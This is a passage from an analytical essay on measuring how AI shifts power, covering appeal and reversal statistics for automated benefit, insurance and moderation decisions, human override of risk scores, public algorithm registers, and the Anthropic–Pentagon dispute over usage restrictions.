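Yet the missing hires may greatly affect who has control later. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. A welfare agency that hires no junior caseworkers saves a little money this year, but in fifteen years it may have no senior caseworkers who can decide a claim without the software.

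### Wages by group and the results of bargaining

A single national share also doesn't show which workers are losing. In the European regions, highly educated workers lost more of their income share to AI than the least educated did, mainly through lower wages. In a follow-up, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) estimate that AI reduced high-skilled workers' total wage cost relative to low-skilled workers' by nearly 7 percent, split about evenly between wages and employment. This narrows a long-standing inequality between the two groups, but both can still lose income share to owners. In the earlier study, low-skilled workers' wages also fell, and slightly higher employment offset only part of the loss.

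Figures on wages and hiring by age, education and occupation would be more useful than workers' total share of income for finding present injustice, and payroll companies can produce them monthly. But they would not show whether low pay came from workers' lost leverage or from another cause, such as a recession.

Bargaining results measure power more directly, because they show what workers won despite an employer's resistance. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI, a gain that wage statistics would not show. A researcher could compare what unions demand with what they win each year, and count the agreements that give staff a say over automation. But a weak union may demand very little and get all of it, which would look like success, and most workers have no union.

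Strikes are a more direct test of workers' leverage. If a company kept 20 percent of its output going without its staff in one strike and 70 percent in the next, the staff have lost leverage, whatever has happened to their pay. Strikes are too rare and too varied to give a national figure, but an employer's contingency plans would often contain an estimate of how much output it could maintain without staff.

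None of these measures covers power that does not come from work. A pensioner who earns no wages has the same vote as a surgeon, and the labor share could rise in a year when a government banned unions and canceled elections.

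## Appeals against automated decisions

When an agency refuses a claim for disability benefit, the applicant has no labor to withhold as leverage, and an appeal is usually the only way to change the result. Contestability is the extent to which people affected by a decision can challenge it and have it changed. Governments, insurers and social media companies already publish some of the numbers needed to measure it.

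Suppose the welfare agency's software recommends refusing a claim from a woman with severe arthritis because her file shows no recent hospital visit, and the caseworker signs the refusal letter. If the letter mentions the missing visit, she can appeal with a note from the family doctor who treats her. An official who had no part in the refusal reads the note and reverses the decision, and she receives the money some months later. Each of these steps can fail, and each has its own measure. The results in the last column are made up.

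| Stage | What to measure | Result for 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Notice rate: the share of refused people who receive the decision in time to act on it | 900 of 1,000 |
| Explanation | The share who learn the main reasons and the software's role | 300 of 1,000 |
| Appeal | Appeal rate: the share of refusals that people appeal | 100 of 1,000 |
| Human review | The share of appeals that a person with authority to reverse the decision examines in full | 90 of 100 |
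| Reversal | Reversal rate: the share of appeals that succeed | 80 of 100 |
| Remedy | Median time from refusal to payment | 120 days |
| Correction of the system | The share of successful appellants whom the software would refuse again | 70 of 80 |

Public statistics usually cover only the appeal and reversal rates. The last row may take the least work to produce, because the agency only has to rerun the 80 files through the current software, without the evidence that came with the appeals. If the software would still refuse 70 of those files, the appeals have helped 80 people but done almost nothing for later applicants with arthritis.

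### What the other 900 files might contain

In the table, 100 people appealed and 80 won. If the appeal rulings are all correct, the agency wrongly refused those 80 people and rightly refused the other 20. Nobody has reviewed the remaining 900 refusals, so the total number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 80 to 980.

With an appeal rate a and a reversal rate r, the wrongful share of all refusals lies between

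a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r)

The distance between these limits is 1 − a, so it does not depend on the reversal rate. When only a tenth of people appeal, reversal rates of 20 percent and 80 percent both leave 90 percentage points of uncertainty.

The 900 refusals that nobody appealed may not have the same 80 percent error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Those with strong evidence may appeal more often, in which case 80 percent is too high for the rest. But the sickest applicants may be both wrongly refused most often and least able to fill in the form, which could make 80 percent too low.

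An audit would greatly narrow the range. Suppose independent reviewers draw 100 of the 900 unappealed files at random and find that 30 refusals were wrongful. Allowing for chance in the draw, about 190 to 350 of the 900 were probably wrongful. Adding the 80 successful appeals brings the total to about 270 to 430, with a best estimate of 350. A sample of 400 files with the same share of wrongful refusals would narrow this to about 320 to 380.

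The audit also gives an estimate of the chance that a wrongly refused person gets the decision reversed, which is the main part of contestability. With 350 wrongful refusals and 80 reversals, that chance is 23 percent. Based on the appeal statistics alone, it could be anywhere from 8 to 100 percent.

Reviewers who only reread the files would miss many errors. The arthritis patient's file contains no hospital visit, and the doctor's note exists only because she appealed. So reviewers have to contact people and ask for the evidence that an appeal would have produced. They should also review some approved claims without knowing the original result, so that they can't just agree with the agency.

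A low appeal rate can mean that people accept the decision, that they don't know they can challenge it, or that they expect to lose. An agency could test these explanations by sending a clearer letter to a randomly chosen half of the people it refuses. If 20 percent of them appeal instead of 10 percent, and the success rate stays at 80 percent, ignorance was keeping people with good cases from appealing. If the letter has no effect, but an offer of free help doubles the number of appeals, people were more likely deterred by the effort of appealing or the expectation of losing.

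### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans for older and disabled Americans, paid for largely by the US government. They often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has the latest national figures. Insurers refused 7.7 percent of requests in full or in part, or 4.1 million. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those refusals, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least partly.

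That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. If every reversal corrected a wrongful refusal, there were between 380,000 and 4 million wrongful refusals. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some requests may have initially lacked required documents, so the insurer was right under its rules to refuse them at first and approve them later.

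Insurers use AI to review requests, but the federal data do not record which decisions involved it, so the automated share is unknown and could be large. The 80.7 percent figure therefore cannot be treated as the error rate of insurers' algorithms.

Differences between insurers are hard to interpret for the same reason. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6 percent of refusals and won 51 percent of those appeals, while Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the refusals its members appealed. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors and reviewers may disagree less often. Alternatively, its members may find it harder to appeal. An audit of unappealed refusals could distinguish between these explanations.

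Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative, requires prior authorization for far fewer services. In 2022, the latest year with comparable data on appeals, providers and patients appealed 19.6 percent of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26.3 percent of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5 percent of refusals and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. One plausible reason for the higher success rate is that people appeal a refused wheelchair only when the case is very strong. If so, that rate is weak evidence about the other 98.5 percent of refusals.

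In January 2026, the government began testing AI and similar technology for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states. It is also piloting the collection of more detailed data from Medicare Advantage plans, broken down by plan and service, and expects to require all plans to report this data in 2027. If it published appeals data from the six states alongside data from elsewhere, researchers could compare reviews with and without AI.

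### Michigan's missing notices

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, software that compared claimants' records with their employers' to look for signs of fraud. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant had stopped checking after finding work. The software treated a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could seize wages and tax refunds.

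Many people learned of the accusation only when they lost the money, usually after the appeal deadline had passed. Under these conditions, a low appeal rate does not indicate whether the accusations were right.

Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern, and in 2015 some of them sued. Later that year the agency stopped using software alone to make fraud findings, then reviewed nearly 63,000 findings from the previous two years. Of about 40,000 that the software had made alone, 85 percent were wrong. Staff had been involved in the other 22,600, and 44 percent of those were also wrong. The review did the work of an audit of unappealed decisions, but it covered every file instead of a sample and came several years late. It put the wrongful share near the top of the possible range.

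The agency finished the review in 2017. Claimants who had also sued for damages reached a $20 million settlement with the state in October 2022, nine years after MiDAS started, and some had gone bankrupt in the meantime.

### Dutch parents who appealed and lost

The calculations above assume that appeal rulings are correct, but in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal they often were not. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious error. It often demanded the whole year's benefit back because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

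Parents did go to court, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court for these cases, accepted the rule that a small defect could cost a family the entire benefit. An analyst who looked at reversal rates in those years might have concluded that the tax authority was nearly always right. If appeal bodies can be wrong in both directions, the range for 1,000 refusals widens from 80–980 to 0–1,000.

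Software was only part of the scandal. A risk model picked applications for officials to check, and for some years its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not learn why the model had given someone a high score. Other parents came under suspicion because human investigators had targeted their childcare agency, and these parents would have suffered even without a model.

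People outside the appeal system exposed the errors. A lawyer in Eindhoven kept pressing the cases of several hundred families, the National Ombudsman criticized their treatment in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry reported on what it called unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later. The government promised victims at least €30,000 each. By 2025, it had recognized about 40,000 parents as victims and was still settling claims, more than a decade after the first families sought a lawyer's help.

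### Hundreds of millions of moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act gives social media users most of the steps in the table. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user reasons and send a record to a public database. The user can complain to the platform, and then to an independent out-of-court dispute body. The act forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, as noted in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a European Parliament question to the European Commission.

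Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records, which eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none of theirs as fully automated, although their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X recorded nearly all its decisions as manual, although it supposedly made them on the day the content appeared. The total automated share is therefore unknown here too, even though the database was built partly to record it.

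Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the same six months, including those from shopping sites. The platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, at least in part, in 39.1 percent of them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports a reversal rate of 30 percent across 165 million complaints since the rules began to apply.

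These data are not enough to calculate a reliable appeal rate. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints. Its transparency report lists 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative, but the database has only 169 million, so the appeal rate is about 6 or 9 percent, depending on which count is used. Neither rate is exact, because people can also complain when TikTok leaves up something they reported.

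The platforms also judge their own decisions at this stage. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent of the decisions it reviewed, while YouTube reversed only 9.6 percent. YouTube may make fewer mistakes or be less willing to admit them. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, more than 90 percent of all such suspensions. The risk of suspension might deter some people with good cases from complaining.

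Very few disputes go further. The outside bodies received 14,989 in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The largest published set of rulings is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Centre read the content and sided with the user | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre read the content and sided with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
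| Platform sent no content, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 59 percent of the cases in which the centre read the content, and 88 percent when default wins are included. A default shows that the platform didn't cooperate, but not whether its original decision was right. Maynard's figure for all the dispute bodies, 85.5 percent against the platforms, does not separate defaults, so it probably overstates how often the bodies found a real mistake.

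The problem is worst for account suspensions. The centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes about them, but platforms supplied the content for fewer than 150, and the rest remain unexamined. Where platforms did supply the content, the centre sided with the user in 35 percent of disputes, well below its average.

Winning may also change nothing, because the rulings do not bind the platforms. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that its complainants got what they wanted 69 percent of the time at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and under 7 percent at Meta's platforms. The paper's writers work either for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. But the Meta figure is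 easier to believe because it is unflattering to a dispute body.

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide and does not get consistent data on whether platforms comply. HateAid (2025), a group that campaigns against online abuse, complains that some other dispute bodies fail to answer for months, and that some platforms provide no reference numbers or no complaint procedure. The statistics omit people who give up at that point.

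### Equal reversal rates, unequal chances

Almost none of these figures show who loses. The Medicare Advantage data are not broken down by patients' income, race or type of disability. Appeals Centre Europe reports results by platform, country and subject. It disagreed with platforms in 70 percent of the cases where they had left up alleged hate speech, including attacks on Roma people and migrants. That suggests which groups the platforms protect poorly, but it does not show which of the people affected file complaints.

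A breakdown of reversal rates alone could also be misleading. Here the welfare agency's 1,000 refusals fall equally on the city and the countryside, and an audit finds the same number of wrongful ones in each:

| | City | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 500 | 500 |
| Wrongful refusals | 175 | 175 |
| Appeals | 80 | 20 |
| Successful appeals | 64 | 16 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wronged people who got the decision changed | 37% | 9% |

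People wronged by a decision are four times as likely to get it changed if they live in the city, even though the appeal system's reversal rate shows no disparity. To detect this gap, auditors need to sample enough files from each group. A random sample of 100 would include only about five people from a group that makes up 5 percent of applicants.

Breaking results down by ethnicity or disability also requires data that European law makes hard to process. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, eased this in July by allowing organizations that deploy high-risk AI to process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The EU's AI Act previously gave that permission only to the systems' providers.

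### The right to contest a decision in the EU

Two European laws would apply to the arthritis patient. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Organizations may generally make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

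The word "solely" leaves a large gap, since the agency can point to the caseworker's signature. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court would have to decide whether a caseworker who spends six minutes with a recommendation to refuse is drawing strongly on it. Data on how often caseworkers depart from the recommendation would be useful evidence.

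Article 86 of the AI Act does not depend on that word. It lets people demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision if the decision relied on the output of a listed high-risk system and seriously affected them. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. But the article gives people a right only to an explanation, so the patient would need another law to get the refusal changed.

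The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the chapter containing Article 86 is not among those delayed. However, the AI Omnibus postponed the rules that classify the systems it covers as high-risk until 2 December 2027, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Read literally, the Act now gives people a right to an explanation from a category of systems that does not yet legally exist. A court might find a way around this, but until December 2027 an agency would have a decent argument for refusing an explanation.

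The act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the welfare agency keeps its current software largely unchanged, applicants could wait almost four years for it to comply.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, one of which would let a company rely on a fully automated decision for a contract even where a human could have made it. The member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations with Parliament come next. The existing article therefore still applies.

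The amendments could also make evidence harder to get. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the amendments would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used GDPR requests for their own data to defend their rights at work. It is much harder to show that a decision was wrong without the record behind it.

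### Power that leaves nobody to complain

We learn most about dangerous concentrations of power from appeals in which the losing side is powerful and doesn't want to comply. We can apply Dahl's subtraction almost directly by taking how often a platform restores a post when a dispute body rules for the user and subtracting how often it restores similar posts when nobody rules. Eder and colleagues' figures don't measure exactly this, because they include cases that the platform corrected on its own early in the proceedings. But if complainants at Meta get what they want less than 7 percent of the time even with those cases included, the dispute body cannot have much power over Meta.

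This matters because extreme power concentration, as Stead and Hobbs define it, requires that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The Dutch state failed its citizens for years, but a lawyer, an ombudsman, reporters and members of parliament eventually forced it to admit the wrong and pay compensation. If the same evidence no longer had any effect, citizens would have lost a means of contesting the state's decisions, and chip counts would not measure that loss. A drop in the largest companies' and government bodies' compliance with courts, regulators and ombudsmen, all at about the same time, would be a warning sign. A drop in compliance with a single dispute body in one year would be very weak evidence.

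Yet many decisions that concentrate power never produce a refusal that someone could appeal. A chief executive who limits the company's strongest model to a few trusted people has refused nobody in particular. When an agency stops hiring junior caseworkers, the people it would have hired don't know it would have hired them. Reversal rates, like welfare weights, could also look excellent in a society run by AI systems, even if its citizens had lost all influence over the rules used to decide appeals.

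Allowing organizations to complain would cover some of what individual appeals miss. Appeals Centre Europe already accepts disputes from organizations, including disputes about harmful posts that a platform has left up. A disability group with a similar right could challenge the welfare agency's scoring threshold, which affects every applicant but never appears in their letters. A researcher could then count how many such challenges led to a new threshold. Outsiders would still have no standing to object to the chief executive's list of trusted users, and may never learn that it exists.

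## Who holds the right to decide inside institutions

A disability group that wants to challenge the welfare agency's scoring threshold first has to find out who set it. The caseworker may blame the software, the managers may say they followed the vendor's advice, and the vendor may reply that the contract leaves the threshold to the agency. A map of decision rights would answer the question, because it shows who has the authority to propose, make, veto, override or reverse a decision.

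### Drawing the map

It is easier to start from decisions than from job titles, because job titles often stay the same when software arrives. Most AI systems involve at least six decisions: buying the system, setting its goal, setting its thresholds, acting on its outputs, overriding them and switching it off. For the fictional welfare agency, the map might look like this:

| Decision | Who decided before | Who proposes now | Who decides now | Who can veto | Who can reverse it |
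|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to assess claims (buying) | Director | IT department | Director | Finance ministry | Director, once the contract ends |
| Which errors matter most (goal) | Caseworkers | Vendor's engineers | Vendor's engineers | Nobody | Vendor, by retraining the model |
| How strict to be (threshold) | Caseworkers | Vendor | Managers | Director | Managers, at any time |
| Whether to refuse a claim (acting on outputs) | Caseworker | Software | Caseworker | Nobody | Appeals official |
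| Whether to pay against the software's advice (overriding) | No such decision | Caseworker | Supervisor | Nobody | Managers |
| Whether to stop using the software (switching off) | No such decision | Managers | Director | Nobody | Director |

Caseworkers used to make three of these decisions and now make one, which they can make alone only when they agree with the software. The vendor now appears in two rows where it had no role before. Applicants do not appear anywhere, although the appeals official acts only if an applicant complains.

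An analyst can fill in most of the table from the contract, the staff manual and the software's permission settings, which record whose account can change a threshold. These sources may conflict. If the manual lets the director switch the software off but only the vendor has the administrator password, the director has to ask the vendor to do it. It also helps to record when somebody last used each right. A veto that nobody has used in ten years may still deter bad proposals, or everyone may have forgotten it.

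The finished map lists the decisions and participants that an analyst needs to count minimal decisive coalitions. But it shows only who has the right to decide, and that person often relies on someone else's judgment.

### Signing without deciding

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. In the paper's model, a superior who has learned enough about the options picks the best one, but otherwise accepts a subordinate's recommendation because choosing blindly would be worse.

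The model also applies when software takes the subordinate's place. Let E be the probability that the caseworker understands a file well enough to judge it independently. If the software always makes a recommendation, it has real authority over a share 1 − E of the files. Suppose caseworkers understood 80 percent of files when they had an hour for each, and understand 10 percent now that they have six minutes. The software's real authority has risen from 20 to 90 percent of files, even though the caseworker still signs every refusal.

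Better software can make this worse. Let α be the probability that the software recommends what an informed caseworker would have chosen. Checking a file changes the result only when the two differ, so the value of checking is proportional to 1 − α. If α rises from 0.90 to 0.98, checking becomes one-fifth as valuable, and a caseworker with too many files will sensibly spend the time on something else. Applicants may even benefit. With E at 10 percent and α at 0.90, 9 percent of files end in a result that an informed caseworker would have rejected. With α at 0.98, the figure is 2 percent even if nobody checks anything. The danger is that α later falls, for instance after a change in the benefit rules, and no caseworker notices.

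Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority, and six minutes per file creates both. They also argue that giving subordinates real authority encourages initiative. The agency's managers have taken this authority away from caseworkers, and a caseworker who cannot act on what an applicant says over the phone will eventually stop calling.

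Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and an official can lose real authority at any of these steps. For example, a file may leave out a doctor's note, the caseworker may have no time to think about the case, or the supervisor may refuse every override. Finding out which step failed is useful because more time per file does not help a caseworker whose supervisor always refuses.

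### What judges do with risk scores

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that a human decision-maker rejects or changes. Some of the best evidence on it comes from American bail decisions, where researchers have randomized whether a judge sees a risk score.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores arrested people on their risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how a court employee numbered cases as they came in, which made it essentially random whether the judge got the assessment. In either case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account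 of the incident.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the decisions with the recommendations, including recommendations that the judge never saw. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
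| Differed when the formula recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Differed when it recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Decisions to impose cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The right-hand column alone could make the algorithm's influence look greater than it was. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it three times out of four, but judges agreed with it 70 percent of the time without seeing it, much as Dahl's drivers kept to the right without his command. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10, and hardly changed how often judges imposed cash bail.

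The overall rate doesn't show that judges rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail but only a ninth of those for release. They therefore used their discretion mostly in favor of defendants.

It is harder to establish whether the judges were right to do so, because nobody can observe what a person would have done if released on easier terms. Randomization solves this problem when comparing decisions made with and without the score, since the two groups of defendants are alike on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Following the algorithm every time would have led to more mistakes about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

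A trial can change how judges behave, because a judge who has seen hundreds of scores may start to guess the missing ones. Decisions with and without scores would then look more alike than they should. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examines how this biases the estimated effect. *Triage Score* (2026) analyzes a trial in four Utah counties that randomized by defendant, so the same person's later arrests stayed in the same group. The Utah judges decided from an electronic file without a live hearing, so the researchers could see everything the judge saw, and any reason for rejecting a recommendation had to come from the file or the judge's own thinking.

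Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011, but judges clearly kept most of their real authority. If they had followed the tool's recommendations in every case, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). It rose by only 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent. Other changes in those years may have contributed to this before-and-after difference.

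The economist Albright used the same reform to study why judges follow recommendations. Kentucky had assessed defendants' risk with an algorithm since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, judges also began receiving a recommendation not to set money bail for lower-risk defendants. Albright compared cases on either side of the risk cut-off, before and after that date. Judges became more lenient in the cases where the system recommended leniency. This should not have happened if recommendations matter only because they help judges predict misconduct, since judges already had the risk scores. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to it if a defendant they released committed a crime.

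So a judge may defer to software without trusting it. The same could happen at the welfare agency, where following the software's advice to refuse a claim is safer for a caseworker's career than paying the claim despite that advice.

Albright also found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The gap could reflect prejudice or information outside the score that differs by race, and the comparison cannot distinguish between them. A single override rate would hide the gap. If judges overrode 20 of 100 lenient recommendations for white defendants and 30 of 100 for Black defendants, the published rate would be 25 percent. Human discretion is also a form of power over the defendant, and researchers looking for present injustice need to know who benefits from it.

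### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two welfare offices both override 2 percent of the software's recommendations. In each office, 30 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Caseworkers in the first office read the files, find 20 of the 30 errors and override those. Caseworkers in the second override 20 recommendations more or less at random to appear attentive, and on average they catch fewer than one error. The override rate doesn't distinguish the two offices, and a programmer's approval rate is ambiguous in the same way when they approve nearly everything a coding agent proposes.

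The two explanations for a low rate, a good system and a passive reviewer, can also both be true. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that a good system tends to produce passive reviewers. Several tests can separate them:

- Hide the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as in Dane County. If caseworkers agree with the software 97 percent of the time without seeing it, a 2 percent override rate is unsurprising. If they agree 70 percent of the time, the recommendation is changing many of their decisions.
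- Plant wrong recommendations and intercept the letters before they go out. With 100 planted errors, the first office should catch about 67 and the second about 2.
- Have independent reviewers decide a sample of overridden and accepted cases without knowing which is which. This shows whether the overrides made decisions better.

Planted errors are the most direct test, but they can annoy staff, and people who know about them may read more carefully for a month. If the test instead hides the recommendation, caseworkers may after some years disagree with the software because they have forgotten how to assess a claim. This would look like independent judgment until somebody checked their answers.

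Asking people to decide before they see the software's recommendation could both test its influence and guard against it. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux describes doing this informally, setting out ideas before consulting a model for fear of accepting whatever it offers. An agency could record a caseworker's first and final answers and count how often they differ. This would take more staff time than the agency probably intended when it bought the software.

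### Can a required human make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. People defer to bad recommendations, reject good ones and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is. The policies also do harm by making it acceptable to deploy a faulty system on the grounds that a human will catch its errors. When the system fails, the agency can blame the frontline worker who signed off.

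Michigan's wrongful fraud findings support much of this. Staff took part in thousands of them, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have prevented those cases.

Human oversight sometimes works. The Dane County judges made fewer mistakes than the algorithm would have made alone. But they were legally trained, had other evidence and could disagree without a supervisor's approval. Their situation was very different from that of a reviewer with six minutes and a recommendation to refuse.

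Lawmakers can require better oversight. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow the people overseeing them to interpret or disregard their output and to stop them, and that those people have the necessary competence and authority. It also mentions the tendency to rely automatically on a machine's output. These provisions strengthen overseers' formal right to decide, but an agency could comply on paper and still give its caseworkers too many files to review properly.

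Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public could review both. The tests above could supply evidence about oversight. An agency would have good evidence if it could show that its caseworkers caught two thirds of planted errors, but not if it could show only a signature on each letter.

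### Public registers of government algorithms

Outsiders rarely get to run such tests, but some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. The United Kingdom has a standard form for describing such tools, and it became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024.

Both registers began with large gaps. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government organizations were using 433 AI systems and that 5 percent of them were in the register. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the form became mandatory. Registers have grown since then, but the number of entries is a poor measure of coverage unless the total number of systems in use is also known.

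The Dutch figure is more useful because the auditors collected their own inventory, so they had a total to divide by. People outside the British government have to assemble an inventory from procurement notices and freedom of information requests, so the Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register of automated government tools. Comparing it with the government's register also shows which departments leave tools out. An omission matters more for a tool that flags benefit fraud than for one that summarizes meeting notes. National security systems are largely exempt, so the registers have the least information about the part of government that a small group would most need in order to seize power.

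The British form has fields for a senior responsible owner, any outside supplier, the human review involved and how people can appeal, and the Dutch register has one for human intervention. An analyst could fill in perhaps half of a decision-rights table from a carefully written entry. The forms have no separate fields for who chose the model's goal, who can change the threshold or who can switch the system off, and they do not require an override rate. A "responsible owner" may also have formal authority over a system that only the supplier understands.

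Agencies write their own entries, so a statement such as "a caseworker makes the final decision" needs checking. Governments could make that possible with little extra work by adding fields for the number of recommendations, the number overridden and the average time per review.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most public dispute over who has the right to decide how AI is used has been between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. After it refused to drop them by a final deadline in February 2026, President Trump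 ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful military operations. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during combat and said the company had asked for a role in approving operations. Michael later said that, according to Anthropic's leaders, the department would need to call them in real time for an exception to the limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that this kind of reserved control creates uncertainty in a system the military depends on.

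Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It agreed that military decisions belong to the department and offered to help move the work to another supplier.

A map of decision rights would show the department proposing and deciding every use, with Anthropic holding a veto over two of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a veto that rested only on contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. Like the caseworker, Anthropic had a formal right but lacked the information to enforce it.

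Anthropic trains each new version of the model, and the department tests it before approving it. The department can veto a new version, but it cannot make Anthropic train the one it would prefer.

The two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. The law behind it concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

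On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), applying a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that it rejected the claim of retaliation.

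On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018. Until then, only one of the two designations remains in effect.

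People who fear extreme concentration of power could object to either side winning outright, because a company that can veto military operations has power that no voter gave it, and a government that no supplier can refuse has lost a check on its use of AI. Judge Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and risking being designated a threat.

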